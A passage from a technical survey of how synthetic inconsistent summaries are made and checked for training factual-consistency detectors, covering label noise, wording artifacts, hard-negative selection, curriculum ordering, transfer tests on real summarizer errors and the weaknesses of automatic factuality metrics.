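- A faithful negative may still teach caution. It contains a name or number that BART was unsure of, and a summarizer that learns to avoid such guesses will make fewer mistakes, even if this particular guess was right.
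- Some of the gain has little to do with errors, because using the summaries of other articles as negatives also helped.

Other losses are more sensitive to noisy negatives. Unlikelihood training with the same samples made BART's XSum summaries worse. The acceptable level of noise therefore depends on how the negatives will be used.

CoFE's negatives were cleaner partly because Wang and colleagues removed the 10% closest to the reference in edit distance. On WikiHow, where the references are very short, the summarizer often reproduced them exactly, so the team also sampled more varied outputs. Removing near-copies is easy but crude, because it can also discard a summary that differs from the reference only by one wrong date, which is the sort of error a detector needs to learn.

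### Does the wording give them away?

The summary-only test trains a classifier on the same summaries and labels but without the source documents. (Papers call it a hypothesis-only test because the second text in an entailment pair is called the hypothesis.) Consistency depends on the source, so a classifier without it should do no better than guessing. Any accuracy above chance comes from clues in the summary, such as a grammatical slip, an odd combination of words or a claim that would be implausible in any article.

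*Falsesum* reports the accuracy of three classifiers on this test. The simplest averages word vectors and ignores word order, the second processes the words in order, and the third is RoBERTa-base.

| Classifier, without the source | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 50.84 | 53.55 | 50.00 |
| Word average | 60.36 | 70.38 | 56.13 |
| Words in order | 68.26 | 73.04 | 57.62 |
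| RoBERTa-base | 82.15 | 78.46 | 69.38 |

Falsesum's negatives are clearly the most natural of the three, but 69 is a long way from 50. One way to interpret these scores is to suppose that a share *g* of the examples give themselves away completely and that the classifier guesses on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{1-g}{2}, \qquad g = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

For RoBERTa, *g* is about 39% on Falsesum and 64% on FactCC. The word-average model does poorly on FactCC because most swaps leave the vocabulary looking normal, but RoBERTa can detect a name or a "not" that doesn't fit its sentence.

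Soleimani and colleagues repeated the test and got nearly the same result for Falsesum, 69.31. Their own NonFactS scored 68.53. With the larger RoBERTa, the scores rose to 73.54 for Falsesum and 72.13 for NonFactS. Because a stronger classifier finds more clues, the test gives only a minimum for how many there are. A detector built on a recent language model could find even more.

Some clues are hard to avoid. For example, a pretrained model may have learned the true year of a famous event, so it can reject a false date without reading the article. Some real summarizer errors must also be detectable this way, so a fairer target than 50 would be the same classifier's score on real, human-labeled errors.

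DocNLI's 78.46 seems to contradict the earlier result that a summary-only classifier barely beat random guessing on the finished dataset, but the two tests probably used different parts of the data. The earlier test measured F1, and random guessing scores 19.9 on F1 only if about one example in eight is consistent, whereas the labels in the table above are almost evenly divided. A dataset can apparently pass the test on one split and fail it on another, so the test should use the examples that will go into training.

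Natural wording does not guarantee a useful training set either. DocNLI does slightly better than FactCC on this test, but in *Falsesum*'s comparison, training on DocNLI produced a much worse detector.

### Giveaways in text by large language models

Fluent text from a large language model also contains clues to its label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tests this on entailment data, where each example is a pair of sentences and the second one follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A BERT classifier trained on only the second sentences of SNLI, a human-written dataset, had an accuracy of 0.72 on other SNLI sentences and 0.88 on sentences by GPT-4, even though it had never trained on GPT-4's text. GPT-4 seems to use the same label-revealing phrasing as human writers, but more consistently.

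Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on sentences from other language models than on SNLI. One shared clue was the opening word "There", which tended to mark a sentence that followed from the first sentence. Using several models to write the errors may therefore reduce the problem less than hoped.

*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, tests whether detectors rely on clues specific to one model. It trained detectors only on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Scores generally changed by no more than 0.05, and on the first of the three tasks by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors are therefore unlikely to have relied on patterns specific to Qwen, but they may have relied on patterns that all three models share. The GPT-4 result suggests that some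 shared patterns exist.

It is better to produce the examples for both labels from the same source. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) describes several attempts at this. In an early attempt, sentences with different labels differed in length and structure. Asking the model to write all the sentences at once fixed that, but words like "inappropriate" still appeared mostly under one label, and the neutral sentences tended to be outlandish. In the final method, Gemini-Pro produced each of the other sentences by changing key words in a single starting sentence, which made them much more alike.

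Another option is to keep the summary fixed and change the source, as MiniCheck does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies this to entailment, using each second sentence in two examples with different first sentences and different labels. A classifier that reads only the second sentence gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right. An ordinary classifier that reads both sentences got 81.6% of the new examples right, but got both examples right in only 63.5% of the pairs. Scoring by pairs is a simple way to expose a detector that relies on the summary's wording.

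In preference training, the length of rejected answers needs a separate check. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to extract the facts that two narratives share or disagree on. Most of its rejected answers come from a weaker model, and the number of items they may add or omit is limited. Answers that replace one item with another make up the largest share because they leave the length nearly unchanged. An example is dropped if no valid wrong answer can be found or constructed.

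A rougher test than the one with RoBERTa takes only minutes. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of invented citations, fits a simple statistical model to three surface features: title length, number of authors and year. The model scored 4.6 points higher than always guessing the more common label, just under the benchmark's limit of five. For summaries, the obvious features would be length, the number of names and the share of words copied from the source. Failing such a test is a clear warning, but passing it is weak evidence because these features would miss most of the clues that RoBERTa finds.

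### Are they hard enough?

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, studied how to choose negatives from a large pool. They worked with long hospital notes, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, and made 66 candidate summaries for each document. Sixty were negatives, made by refilling noun phrases and by swapping scientific terms and numbers, at a light and a heavy setting. The other six were the reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it.

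Only four candidates per document fitted in the graphics card's memory during training, so Adams and colleagues had to select two positives and two negatives. They compared nine ways of selecting them, using a contrastive loss like CLIFF's and keeping everything else the same. The scores combine three automatic measures of faithfulness. A score of 0 matches the summarizer before this training, and 1 would be an improvement of one standard deviation.

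| Selection | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: unlikely positives, likely negatives | .174 | .215 | .147 | .179 |
| Least varied wording within each label | .315 | .101 | .093 | .170 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness score | .297 | .112 | .039 | .149 |
| Positives that copy most, negatives that copy least | .278 | .046 | .067 | .131 |
| Random | .133 | .085 | .165 | .128 |
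| Middling faithfulness scores | .160 | .037 | .169 | .122 |
| Most varied wording within each label | .290 | .043 | .029 | .121 |
| Largest gap in faithfulness score | .313 | .011 | .018 | .114 |
| Easy: likely positives, unlikely negatives | .177 | .002 | .071 | .083 |

"Likely" means the summarizer gives the text a high probability. The hard selection has the best average and the easy one the worst. A summarizer learns little from rejecting a sentence it would never have written. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works best when it surprises the model, that is, when the model is at least as likely to write the wrong summary as the right one.

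Hard selection is best only on chemistry. On the hospital notes, it does no better than easy selection and ranks seventh of nine, and on the biomedical papers it ranks third, behind random selection. It also changes the positives along with the negatives, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the negatives alone.

Adams and colleagues also recommend negatives that copy a lot of wording from the source. This is partly an inference, because none of their nine selections deliberately picks such negatives. They did test negatives that copy as little as possible, which averaged .131, almost exactly the mean of all nine selections (.133). They reason that copied text is more likely under the summarizer and so makes a harder negative. The advice is plausible even without a direct test, because the model can't reject a negative built from the article's own phrases for containing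 unfamiliar words, so it has to learn how the facts relate to each other.

Experts with chemistry doctorates, who were among the paper's authors, counted errors in abstracts generated for 25 chemistry papers. The average fell from 3.24 per abstract before the training to 1.90 after training with the hard selection. Intrinsic errors fell from 2.00 to 1.10 and extrinsic errors from 1.24 to 0.81. The experts also ranked the abstracts produced after this training slightly lower for coverage of the important points. In the example Adams and colleagues discuss, the more faithful abstract was much shorter than the others, so some of the improvement may come from including less content.

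A refilled summary may be likely because it is correct, so choosing likely negatives risks choosing correct summaries. On chemistry papers, the lightly refilled summaries scored 0.75 on an automatic fact check and the references scored 0.76. On the hospital notes, every kind of positive and negative candidate scored 0.52. The fact check evidently doesn't separate correct summaries from incorrect ones there, so selecting by difficulty could easily have picked mislabeled examples.

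### Subtle differences need accurate labels

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, show how much the labels matter when two summaries are nearly identical. They had a summarizer write both summaries in each pair and trained it with DPO to prefer the more consistent one. The rejected summary only has to be less consistent than the other, not wrong in itself.

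Ye and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which summary in a pair is better. An older rule of thumb always prefers the output of beam search, which looks for the most probable summary as a whole. Their method scores both summaries with two automatic measures that need little compute and keeps only the pairs on which the measures agree. This discarded 27% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The table gives AlignScore results for BART on XSum, where BART started at 61.9.

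| Beam search's first choice paired with | Similarity | Rule of thumb | Two measures agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| its second choice | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| a word-by-word best guess | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| a random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

The rule of thumb that beam search's first choice is the better summary does little better than chance on similar pairs. Before training, the first and second choices have average AlignScores of 61.9 and 61.5, so the first is often no better. A random sample averages only 19.2, so the rule is mostly right when the first choice is paired with one, but those two summaries differ in so many ways that the model learns little about facts from them. When the labels are checked, similar pairs work best.

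The jump to 86.6 probably overstates the benefit, because one of the two measures used for labeling judges entailment, as AlignScore does. The models were therefore partly trained on what the test measures. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it preferred the new BART summaries only 51.4% of the time. Newer models gained much less, with Llama-3.2-3B improving by 2.6 points and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 0.7. The agreement filter lowered the score in five of 16 comparisons.

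Ye and colleagues' pairs are even closer to the model's own output than the negatives that made Duong and colleagues' summarizer repeat itself. The results probably differ because Duong and colleagues paired unchecked samples with human-written references, whereas both summaries in Ye and colleagues' pairs have the same author and the label is checked.

### Putting easy errors first

Difficulty can also determine the order of training. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Teaching with Lies* to train detectors of wrong answers to questions. They used MiniCheck to estimate the probability that the supplied text supports each wrong answer, and treated answers with a high probability as hard because MiniCheck wrongly rated them as supported. They discarded answers below 0.25 and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

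Their 3-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 75.9 on medical questions and 75.3 on general ones, compared with 69.4 and 63.1 when the wrong answers came in random order. (Another table in the paper gives 73.3 instead of 75.3.) The 1-billion-parameter detector's larger gain on medical questions, from 52.8 to 66.4, doesn't show that it got better at detecting wrong answers. Its accuracy there is only 52.7% because it calls nearly every answer wrong, which is enough for an F1 of about 67 when half the answers are wrong.

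The comparison of cut-offs is more useful for deciding what to throw away. These are the larger detector's average F1 scores:

| Support probabilities kept | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.743 |
| 0.25 and above | 0.756 |
| 0.75 and below | 0.714 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.712 |

Dropping the easiest errors improves results by about one point, while dropping the hardest lowers them by three or four. Someone who cleans a set of negatives by discarding everything a detector labels as supported would remove the most valuable examples along with the mislabeled ones.

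*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) tests the order of examples more cleanly, on models that describe images. When the hard examples came first, a score for invented objects (lower is better) worsened from 10.0 after the first stage to 12.3 at the end. Results improved steadily when the easy examples came first. Neither experiment involved summaries, so ordering is worth trying but doesn't replace checking the labels.

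### A checking procedure

The following steps should find the worst problems before any expensive training:

1. Draw at least 200 negatives at random and read each against its source document. If a share *p* turns out to be true, the margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a sample of *n*. With *p* near 16%, that is 5 points for 200 summaries and 10 points for 50. Read at least 100 of any error type that needs its own estimate. *HALLMARK* warns that the 5 to 20 real examples it had per type were too few to show that real and synthetic errors are alike.
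2. Read 100 positives too, especially if they are XSum references.
3. Discard negatives that follow from the reference summary, as AMRFact's filter does. Run two different detectors on the rest. If both find a negative supported, have a person or a stronger model read it before discarding it, because it may be a good, subtle error.
4. Train a summary-only classifier on 80% of the examples and test it on the other 20%, keeping all versions of a summary on the same side of the split. If it scores well above the 69 of Falsesum and NonFactS, look for the words or lengths it relies on and change how the summaries are made. Having the same model make harmless edits to the positives is a good start.
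5. Discard negatives that are garbled, off topic or obviously false. Keep the difficult ones whose labels have passed step 3, and try training from easy to hard.
6. Read a fresh sample of 200, since filtering changes the mix. A detector can probably tolerate one wrong label in ten. For preference training on nearly identical summaries, discard every pair whose label is in doubt.

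## Testing whether the negatives prepare a model for real errors

A detector trained on negatives that pass every check in the last section can still learn little about the errors that summarizers make. Goyal and Durrett's detectors, trained on rule-made errors, scored above 94 on new errors of the same kind but near 50 on real XSum errors. Finding out whether a set of negatives avoids this problem requires training a detector on it and testing that detector on real summarizer errors.

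Invented errors can also serve as test data, but an error that is useful for training may make a poor test, and vice versa. Most of the controlled evidence about training dates from 2023 or earlier, while much of the later work concerns tests.

### What a fair test needs

A comparison of rule-made and model-generated negatives should meet these conditions:

- Both sets have the same number of examples and the same balance of labels. FactCC has about a million examples and MiniCheck's two methods made 14,000, so a comparison of the published detectors is partly a comparison of sizes.
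- The same pretrained model trains on each set, with the same settings.
- The test summaries come from summarizers that nobody asked to make errors, and people labeled them.
- At least one test set comes from a domain that neither training set drew on. That means new source documents and also a new style of summary.
- Another detector trains on general entailment data alone. Without this baseline, a set of negatives can look good merely because it does less harm than the other one.

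*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) gives similar advice for detectors that read a model's internal states. It recommends tuning on one dataset and testing on another, even for methods with only a few settings to adjust. It also recommends comparing the detectors with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training set.

The researchers should also decide in advance how to score predictions. In an example from *Mycelium*, a single prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

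### Five training sets on equal terms

Gekhman and colleagues came close to this design in 2023. They trained T5-11B on 100,000 examples with balanced labels from each of five methods, one method at a time, using only data made from CNN/DM articles. They then repeated the training with ANLI, a human-written entailment dataset, mixed in. The table gives the average ROC-AUC on human-labeled summaries, separately for three test sets of CNN/DM articles and three of XSum articles.

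| Synthetic data | CNN/DM, alone | CNN/DM, with ANLI | XSum, alone | XSum, with ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.1 | – | 85.0 |
| FactCC rules | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 83.0 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

On their own, Falsesum's refilled negatives beat the FactCC rules by six points on CNN/DM and by almost five on XSum. But on XSum, both score far below a detector trained without synthetic data, which scores 85.0. FactEdit, the other refilling method, scores about the same as the rules on both datasets.

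When ANLI is mixed into the training data, the order on XSum reverses, and the detector scores 81.3 with the rule-made errors and 75.4 with Falsesum's. Adding the rule-made errors to ANLI lowers the XSum score by about four points, and adding Falsesum's lowers it by almost ten. The small T5-base detector does better on XSum with the rule-made errors even without ANLI, scoring 68.5 against 63.2. In this experiment, then, refilled negatives are better than rule-made ones if the detector will check summaries like those it trained on, but they can be worse if it will check other kinds.

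The experiment doesn't show what causes the damage. One possible cause is the shortage of extrinsic errors in Falsesum's data, which may also explain NonFactS's weakness on XSum. But the FactCC swaps are also intrinsic errors, and they did less harm when the training data included ANLI. Perhaps a detector trained on 100,000 lightly edited references learns to detect traces of editing, which a freely written summary doesn't have.

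Scores on single test sets are unreliable in this experiment. The paper reports the ANLI-only detector twice, once with the scores from earlier work and once in this comparison. Its score rises from 82.1 to 90.7 on FRANK between the two reports and falls from 89.4 to 83.4 on the CNN/DM part of QAGS, though its overall averages differ by only 0.7. A lead of a few points on one dataset therefore means little, but a ten-point loss averaged over three datasets is harder to dismiss. Several training runs per condition would resolve this uncertainty.

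### New articles, familiar summaries

TrueTeacher is the only one of the five that doesn't lower the XSum score, though the gain is only 0.7 on its own and 1.0 with ANLI. On the XSum part of QAGS, it scores slightly lower than ANLI alone (86.5 against 88.0). Gekhman and colleagues treat the XSum results as evidence of robustness to a new domain and suggest that model-written summaries make the training data more varied.

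A simpler explanation is that the detector had already trained on summaries in the style of the XSum test sets, even though the articles were new to it. The five T5 models that wrote TrueTeacher's summaries had all been trained on XSum, so they wrote short, abstract summaries of CNN/DM articles and probably made the kinds of errors that training on XSum encourages. The summaries in the XSum test sets came from other models trained on XSum. Detectors trained on examples from Falsesum, FactEdit or the FactCC rules lacked this advantage, because those examples come from CNN/DM references or articles.

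The CNN/DM results are some evidence that TrueTeacher's data also carry over to a different style. TrueTeacher scored five points above the ANLI baseline and one point below Falsesum there, with familiar articles but an unfamiliar style. However, the experiment never tested TrueTeacher on unfamiliar articles and an unfamiliar style together.

One could check this directly by training the same T5 summarizers on CNN/DM instead, keeping everything else the same, and testing the resulting detector on XSum. If its score fell toward Falsesum's, the style of the summaries would be the main reason for TrueTeacher's lead.

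### Better summaries or better labels

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in two ways: models wrote its summaries freely, and FLAN-PaLM labeled them. Gekhman and colleagues tested these differences separately in the experiments mentioned earlier. They relabeled Falsesum's examples, and they randomly flipped TrueTeacher's labels until their estimated accuracy matched that of Falsesum's labels. All four sets also include ANLI.

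| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited references | Falsesum's own | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Edited references | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Freely written | FLAN-PaLM's, with random flips | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Freely written | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 | 81.9 |

With the large detector, either change alone gives more than four-fifths of the gain from making both, so the second change adds only about one point. With the small detector, the second change adds about three points.

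This is the best available evidence on why collected errors beat refilled ones, and it suggests that realistic wording is only part of the reason. But the scores are averages over all the test sets, so they don't show whether relabeling fixes Falsesum's collapse on XSum or only improves the results on CNN/DM. FLAN-PaLM also relabeled the reference summaries used as positives, and some of the improvement may come from catching unsupported material in them.

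### A few thousand human labels

Luo, Fan and colleagues, in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, argue for abandoning synthetic errors and making better use of existing human labels. They took the development sets of the six datasets in the SummaC benchmark and removed every summary that shared an article with a test set. They used the remaining 2,857 summaries to train DeBERTa, a pretrained model with 0.9 billion parameters that had already been trained on MNLI.

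A model of this size would normally memorize so few examples. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. Training changed only 0.14% of the parameters and required only one consumer graphics card.

Their detector averages a balanced accuracy of 75.8 on the benchmark, ahead of MFMA (69.6) and of ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning (74.0). These detectors have different base models, however. The informative comparison is with the same DeBERTa, trained in the same way on FactCC's rule-made errors:

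| Training data | CoGenSumm | FactCC | FRANK | SummEval | Polytope | XSumFaith | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 82.3 | 91.0 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 51.0 | 57.7 | 75.8 |
| Human labels from the other five datasets | 77.4 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 57.9 | 63.1 | 76.7 |
| FactCC rules | 78.0 | 89.3 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 74.4 |

Training on a few thousand human labels beats training on rule-based corruptions by only 1.4 points on average. It does clearly better on FRANK and SummEval but clearly worse on Polytope and XSumFaith, the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated.

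Luo and colleagues attribute the two poor results to the extreme imbalance of those datasets, and the training counts support this. Only 45 of the training summaries come from XSumFaith, and about three of those are consistent. FRANK contributes about five more consistent XSum summaries, so the detector had roughly eight to learn from and very likely learned to reject nearly all XSum summaries. The test sets are also imbalanced. About 41 of Polytope's 634 test summaries are consistent, and half of the balanced accuracy depends on those 41, which alone gives the score a margin of error of up to eight points.

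The middle row is closer to a real transfer test, because the detector trained on the other five datasets. It still outperforms the rules by 2.3 points on average. But Luo and colleagues apparently used labeled examples from the held-out dataset to choose which version of the model to keep, so that dataset was not entirely unseen. Most of the other datasets also come from CNN/DM.

The base model matters more than either kind of training data. The original FactCC detector averages 62.9 on this benchmark, so a newer model and training method add more than 11 points with the same rules. The experiment includes no result for DeBERTa without either training set, so it cannot show how much the rule-made errors contributed.

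The rule-trained DeBERTa also does better on XSumFaith than expected from the collapse described above, probably because it started with entailment training, which LoRA left almost untouched. In the other experiment, T5-11B scored a ROC-AUC of 55.0 on Maynez and colleagues' summaries after training on the rules alone and 71.5 with ANLI added. Both results suggest keeping general entailment data in the training whenever the negatives come from a narrow source.

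### Errors that invented negatives miss

Luo and colleagues chose human labels after examining which real errors existing detectors miss. They used FRANK, which labels error types, to compare MFMA with SummaC-Conv, a detector that relies mainly on entailment data. The table gives the share of each error type that MFMA, SummaC-Conv and the team's own detector accepted as consistent.

| Error type | MFMA | SummaC-Conv | Human labels |
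|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun with the wrong referent | 67.9% | 67.9% | 51.9% |
| Wrong link between statements | 66.7% | 57.1% | 47.6% |
| Grammar | 30.6% | 31.6% | 23.5% |
| Wrong predicate | 21.9% | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| Wrong entity | 20.6% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 20.0% | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| Material from outside the article | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

A typical pronoun error comes from an article in which Mr Katter says the Government believes that Mr Gordon would quit after an accusation of domestic violence. In the summary, Mr Katter says "he would quit". Every word comes from the article, and the summary is wrong only because it omits Gordon's name, so "he" seems to refer to Mr Katter. Swapping a pronoun or refilling a noun phrase would rarely produce this kind of error.

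Another article reports goldfish of up to 2 kg and koi carp of up to 8 kg and a metre long. The summary attributes the carp's size to the goldfish. Summarizers make such errors by combining pieces of the source, often from different sentences, while most of the older methods change one phrase at a time.

Luo and colleagues conclude that rules will always lag behind, because someone has to notice a type of error before writing a rule for it. This criticism was fair for the methods they examined, but it is weaker now that AMRFact can reverse the order of events and a language model can write an error like the goldfish one on request.

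These errors may also be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to synthetic data. SummaC-Conv misses them about as often as MFMA does, and the detector with human labels misses about half. For wrong links between statements, the percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 21 errors. If so, the detectors differ by only two to four summaries.

### Training on errors written by newer models

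None of these experiments includes errors written by a large language model. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of ten human-labeled datasets used in *MiniCheck*, can be used to test models on such errors. Its roughly 13,000 test examples cover news summaries by older systems, language-model summaries of interviews and meetings, answers based on retrieved documents, and claims from Wikipedia.

A 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 trained only on ANLI has an average balanced accuracy of 61.4 on this benchmark. MiniCheck's best detector, the same model trained with examples that GPT-4 helped write, reaches 74.7. Accuracy rises on all ten datasets, including from 51.2 to 69.9 on CNN/DM summaries and from 60.0 to 74.3 on XSum. Model-made training data can therefore help detect real errors on both, which the older refilling methods did not do.

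The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of MiniCheck's 14,000 examples, because the ANLI data changed too. The baseline trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, whereas MiniCheck's detector used only 21,000 difficult ones alongside its own. Both detectors also use a fixed threshold of 0.5. A detector can rank summaries well and still do badly on this test if most of its scores fall on one side of the threshold, so some of the gain may come from correcting where the scores fall. *MiniCheck* reports a similar pattern with a separate threshold for each dataset, so this is probably not the main reason for the gain. A larger problem is that the comparison has no detector trained on 14,000 rule-made errors, so the result shows that MiniCheck's examples are useful but not that they are more useful than swaps.

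*HalluPeer* provides another transfer test, on scientific peer reviews. Its best-known result is for a detector, Qwen3-32B, trained only on reviews into which a language model had inserted errors. The researchers then had people check 1,161 real reviews from a later conference. The check turned up 20 genuine errors, and the detector found all of them.

It also raised a false alarm on 22.1% of the correct reviews, or about 252 of them, so only about one alarm in 14 was right. With so few real errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 85%. The result shows that training on invented errors can transfer to real ones, but someone using the detector would spend most of their time reading correct reviews.

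*PrefixNLI* combines both kinds of training data, using TrueTeacher's summaries for a realistic mix of errors and GPT-4 to invent subtle ones. This is a sensible compromise, and a fair test should include such a mixture as a separate condition.

### Old detectors on new summaries

Detectors trained on errors from one generation of summarization models can do badly on errors from the next. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested published detectors on summaries by BART-era systems (AggreFact) and on three collections of summaries by language models. The table gives balanced accuracy when each method judges a whole summary at once.

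| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher, 11 billion parameters | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

TrueTeacher scores 16 points lower on RAGTruth and 20 points lower on meetings than on the old summaries. GPT-4o does slightly better on these two sets than on the old summaries, so they are not simply harder to judge. On meetings, both the source documents and the style of summary are new to TrueTeacher, a combination its own experiment did not test. The drop there is what one would expect if a detector trained on T5's errors learned mainly about similar errors.

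But this table compares finished detectors, which differ in much more than their negatives. The small MiniCheck loses nearly as much as TrueTeacher on meetings, although GPT-4 helped to write its training data. It was built to check single sentences, and when another model first splits the summaries into separate claims, its scores rise to 70.5 on RAGTruth and 67.6 on meetings, while TrueTeacher stays below 60 on both. The larger MiniCheck does well with or without this splitting, but its base model is about 20 times the size. The table is therefore weak evidence about which negatives to train on, though it is a good reason to retest an old detector before using it on a new model's summaries.

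All four do badly on *FaithBench*, which deliberately uses summaries that detectors disagreed about. TrueTeacher and GPT-4o were among those detectors, so the benchmark is biased against those two in particular. MiniCheck was not used in the selection and still scored only about 55.

The labels are more useful than the ranking. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", annotators could label an addition "benign" (unsupported but true or reasonable) or "questionable". For 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, a benign addition was the worst problem. Even experts often disagreed at first, and in some batches their agreement was as low as chance. Agreement improved greatly after they discussed their differences.

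The original study counts benign additions as consistent and questionable ones as errors, while the later comparison drops both. This choice alone can raise or lower a detector's score. It also matters for training negatives, because the strict definition in this literature counts every benign addition as an error.

Human labels can help without any training. When the later project gave o3-mini, a reasoning model, the annotations of nine other summaries of the same article, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0, from a best of 68.8 without them. This only works for articles that people have already annotated, but it suggests that a benchmark is most valuable when it has several labeled summaries of each document.

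### Invented errors and real conversations as tests

The next three studies use their examples only for testing, so they can't show which negatives are good for training a detector.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and checked whether automatic scores fell as the errors increased. One of the measures was FEQA, which asks questions about a summary and compares the answers with the article. Its score on XSum fell from 27.9 with no errors to 23.2, 20.1 and 15.8 as the number of wrong entities rose. But on 250 real summaries by T5, its correlation with the number of errors was 0.04, where a good measure would have a clearly negative correlation.

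Most scores that failed on the inserted errors also failed on the real ones. A test with inserted errors can therefore rule out a bad detector with little effort, but passing it is only weak evidence that a detector will catch real errors.

Invented errors can be harder to detect than real ones. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) had people insert a single error into each of 889 summaries from CNN/DM. In a summary about two football clubs that want more "homegrown" players, the annotator changed "homegrown" to "foreign". Automatic measures had a ROC-AUC of 50% to 70% at separating the edited summaries from the originals, compared with 70% to 84% on existing collections of model-written summaries. Part of the difference is that a real faulty summary may contain several errors, and a detector only has to find one. Summarizers also gave the edited summaries a lower probability, so these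 difficult examples don't match what a summarizer would write.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a benchmark whose questions and errors both come from real use. It consists of 400 conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%), and in 60% of the answers on mathematics and numbers.

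Six open models tried to find the errors without further training. The best, Qwen-3-32B, had an F1 of 63.9, and majority votes among several models did no better. Flagging every answer would score 47.8, and three of the six models beat that by only three or four points.

This benchmark is only partly relevant to summaries, because in 157 of the 251 cases the answer conflicts with facts about the world and there is no source document to check. The answers also come from models that are now more than three years old. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, because agreement among the three annotators was moderate (0.59) and one person labeled the second half alone. The benchmark's advantage over any set of planted errors is that nobody designed its error rate or its mix of topics.

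### Measuring an improved summarizer

Testing transfer has a further difficulty with a summarizer, because each experiment produces new summaries that a person or a program has to judge. Most projects use automatic scores.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested what automatic factuality scores respond to. They trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. Every score they tested did much worse on the summaries for which these features were misleading. The test partly guarantees this result, because it singles out summaries with misleading features, but the result still shows how much the scores depend on those features.

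They then took faulty summaries for which people had written minimal corrections, and had GPT-4 make harmless changes to the same summaries. A good score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless change. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. The scores from AlignScore and several others changed a lot after harmless changes, and MiniCheck often gave a lower score when a sentence was reworded to include "not" but kept its meaning.

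Adding an empty phrase could raise a score about as much as correcting an error. Adding a sentence that said the summary agrees with the document raised AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. Adding the words "The document discusses" to a claim that water has a "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these two examples because the effect was large, but the average increase was still 0.1 to 0.15 for most of the specialized detectors.

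GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was much harder to fool, but it tended to rely on prior knowledge. When documents contained false statements, it preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with accurate documents. Under the definition of consistency used here, the supported summary is the right answer even if the document is wrong.

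These findings weaken the evidence from automatic metrics on training summarizers. In CLIFF's experiments on XSum, for example, using BART's own low-confidence samples as negatives instead of simple entity swaps changed QuestEval by only a few hundredths of a point. That difference is too small to show which negatives are better, since the score barely responds to corrections. The larger AlignScore gains of later methods are harder to dismiss, but some of them could also come from the summarizer adopting wording that the detector scores highly.

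Human judgments avoid this problem only if there are enough of them. In Wang and colleagues' results on XSum, one summarizer was faithful 64% of the time and another 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a study would need about 960 judged summaries from each system. The human evaluations of CLIFF and CoFE used 100 per dataset. Having both systems summarize the same documents would reduce the number needed somewhat. For a study with a small budget, it makes more sense to compare two sets of negatives thoroughly than to compare six with 100 summaries each.
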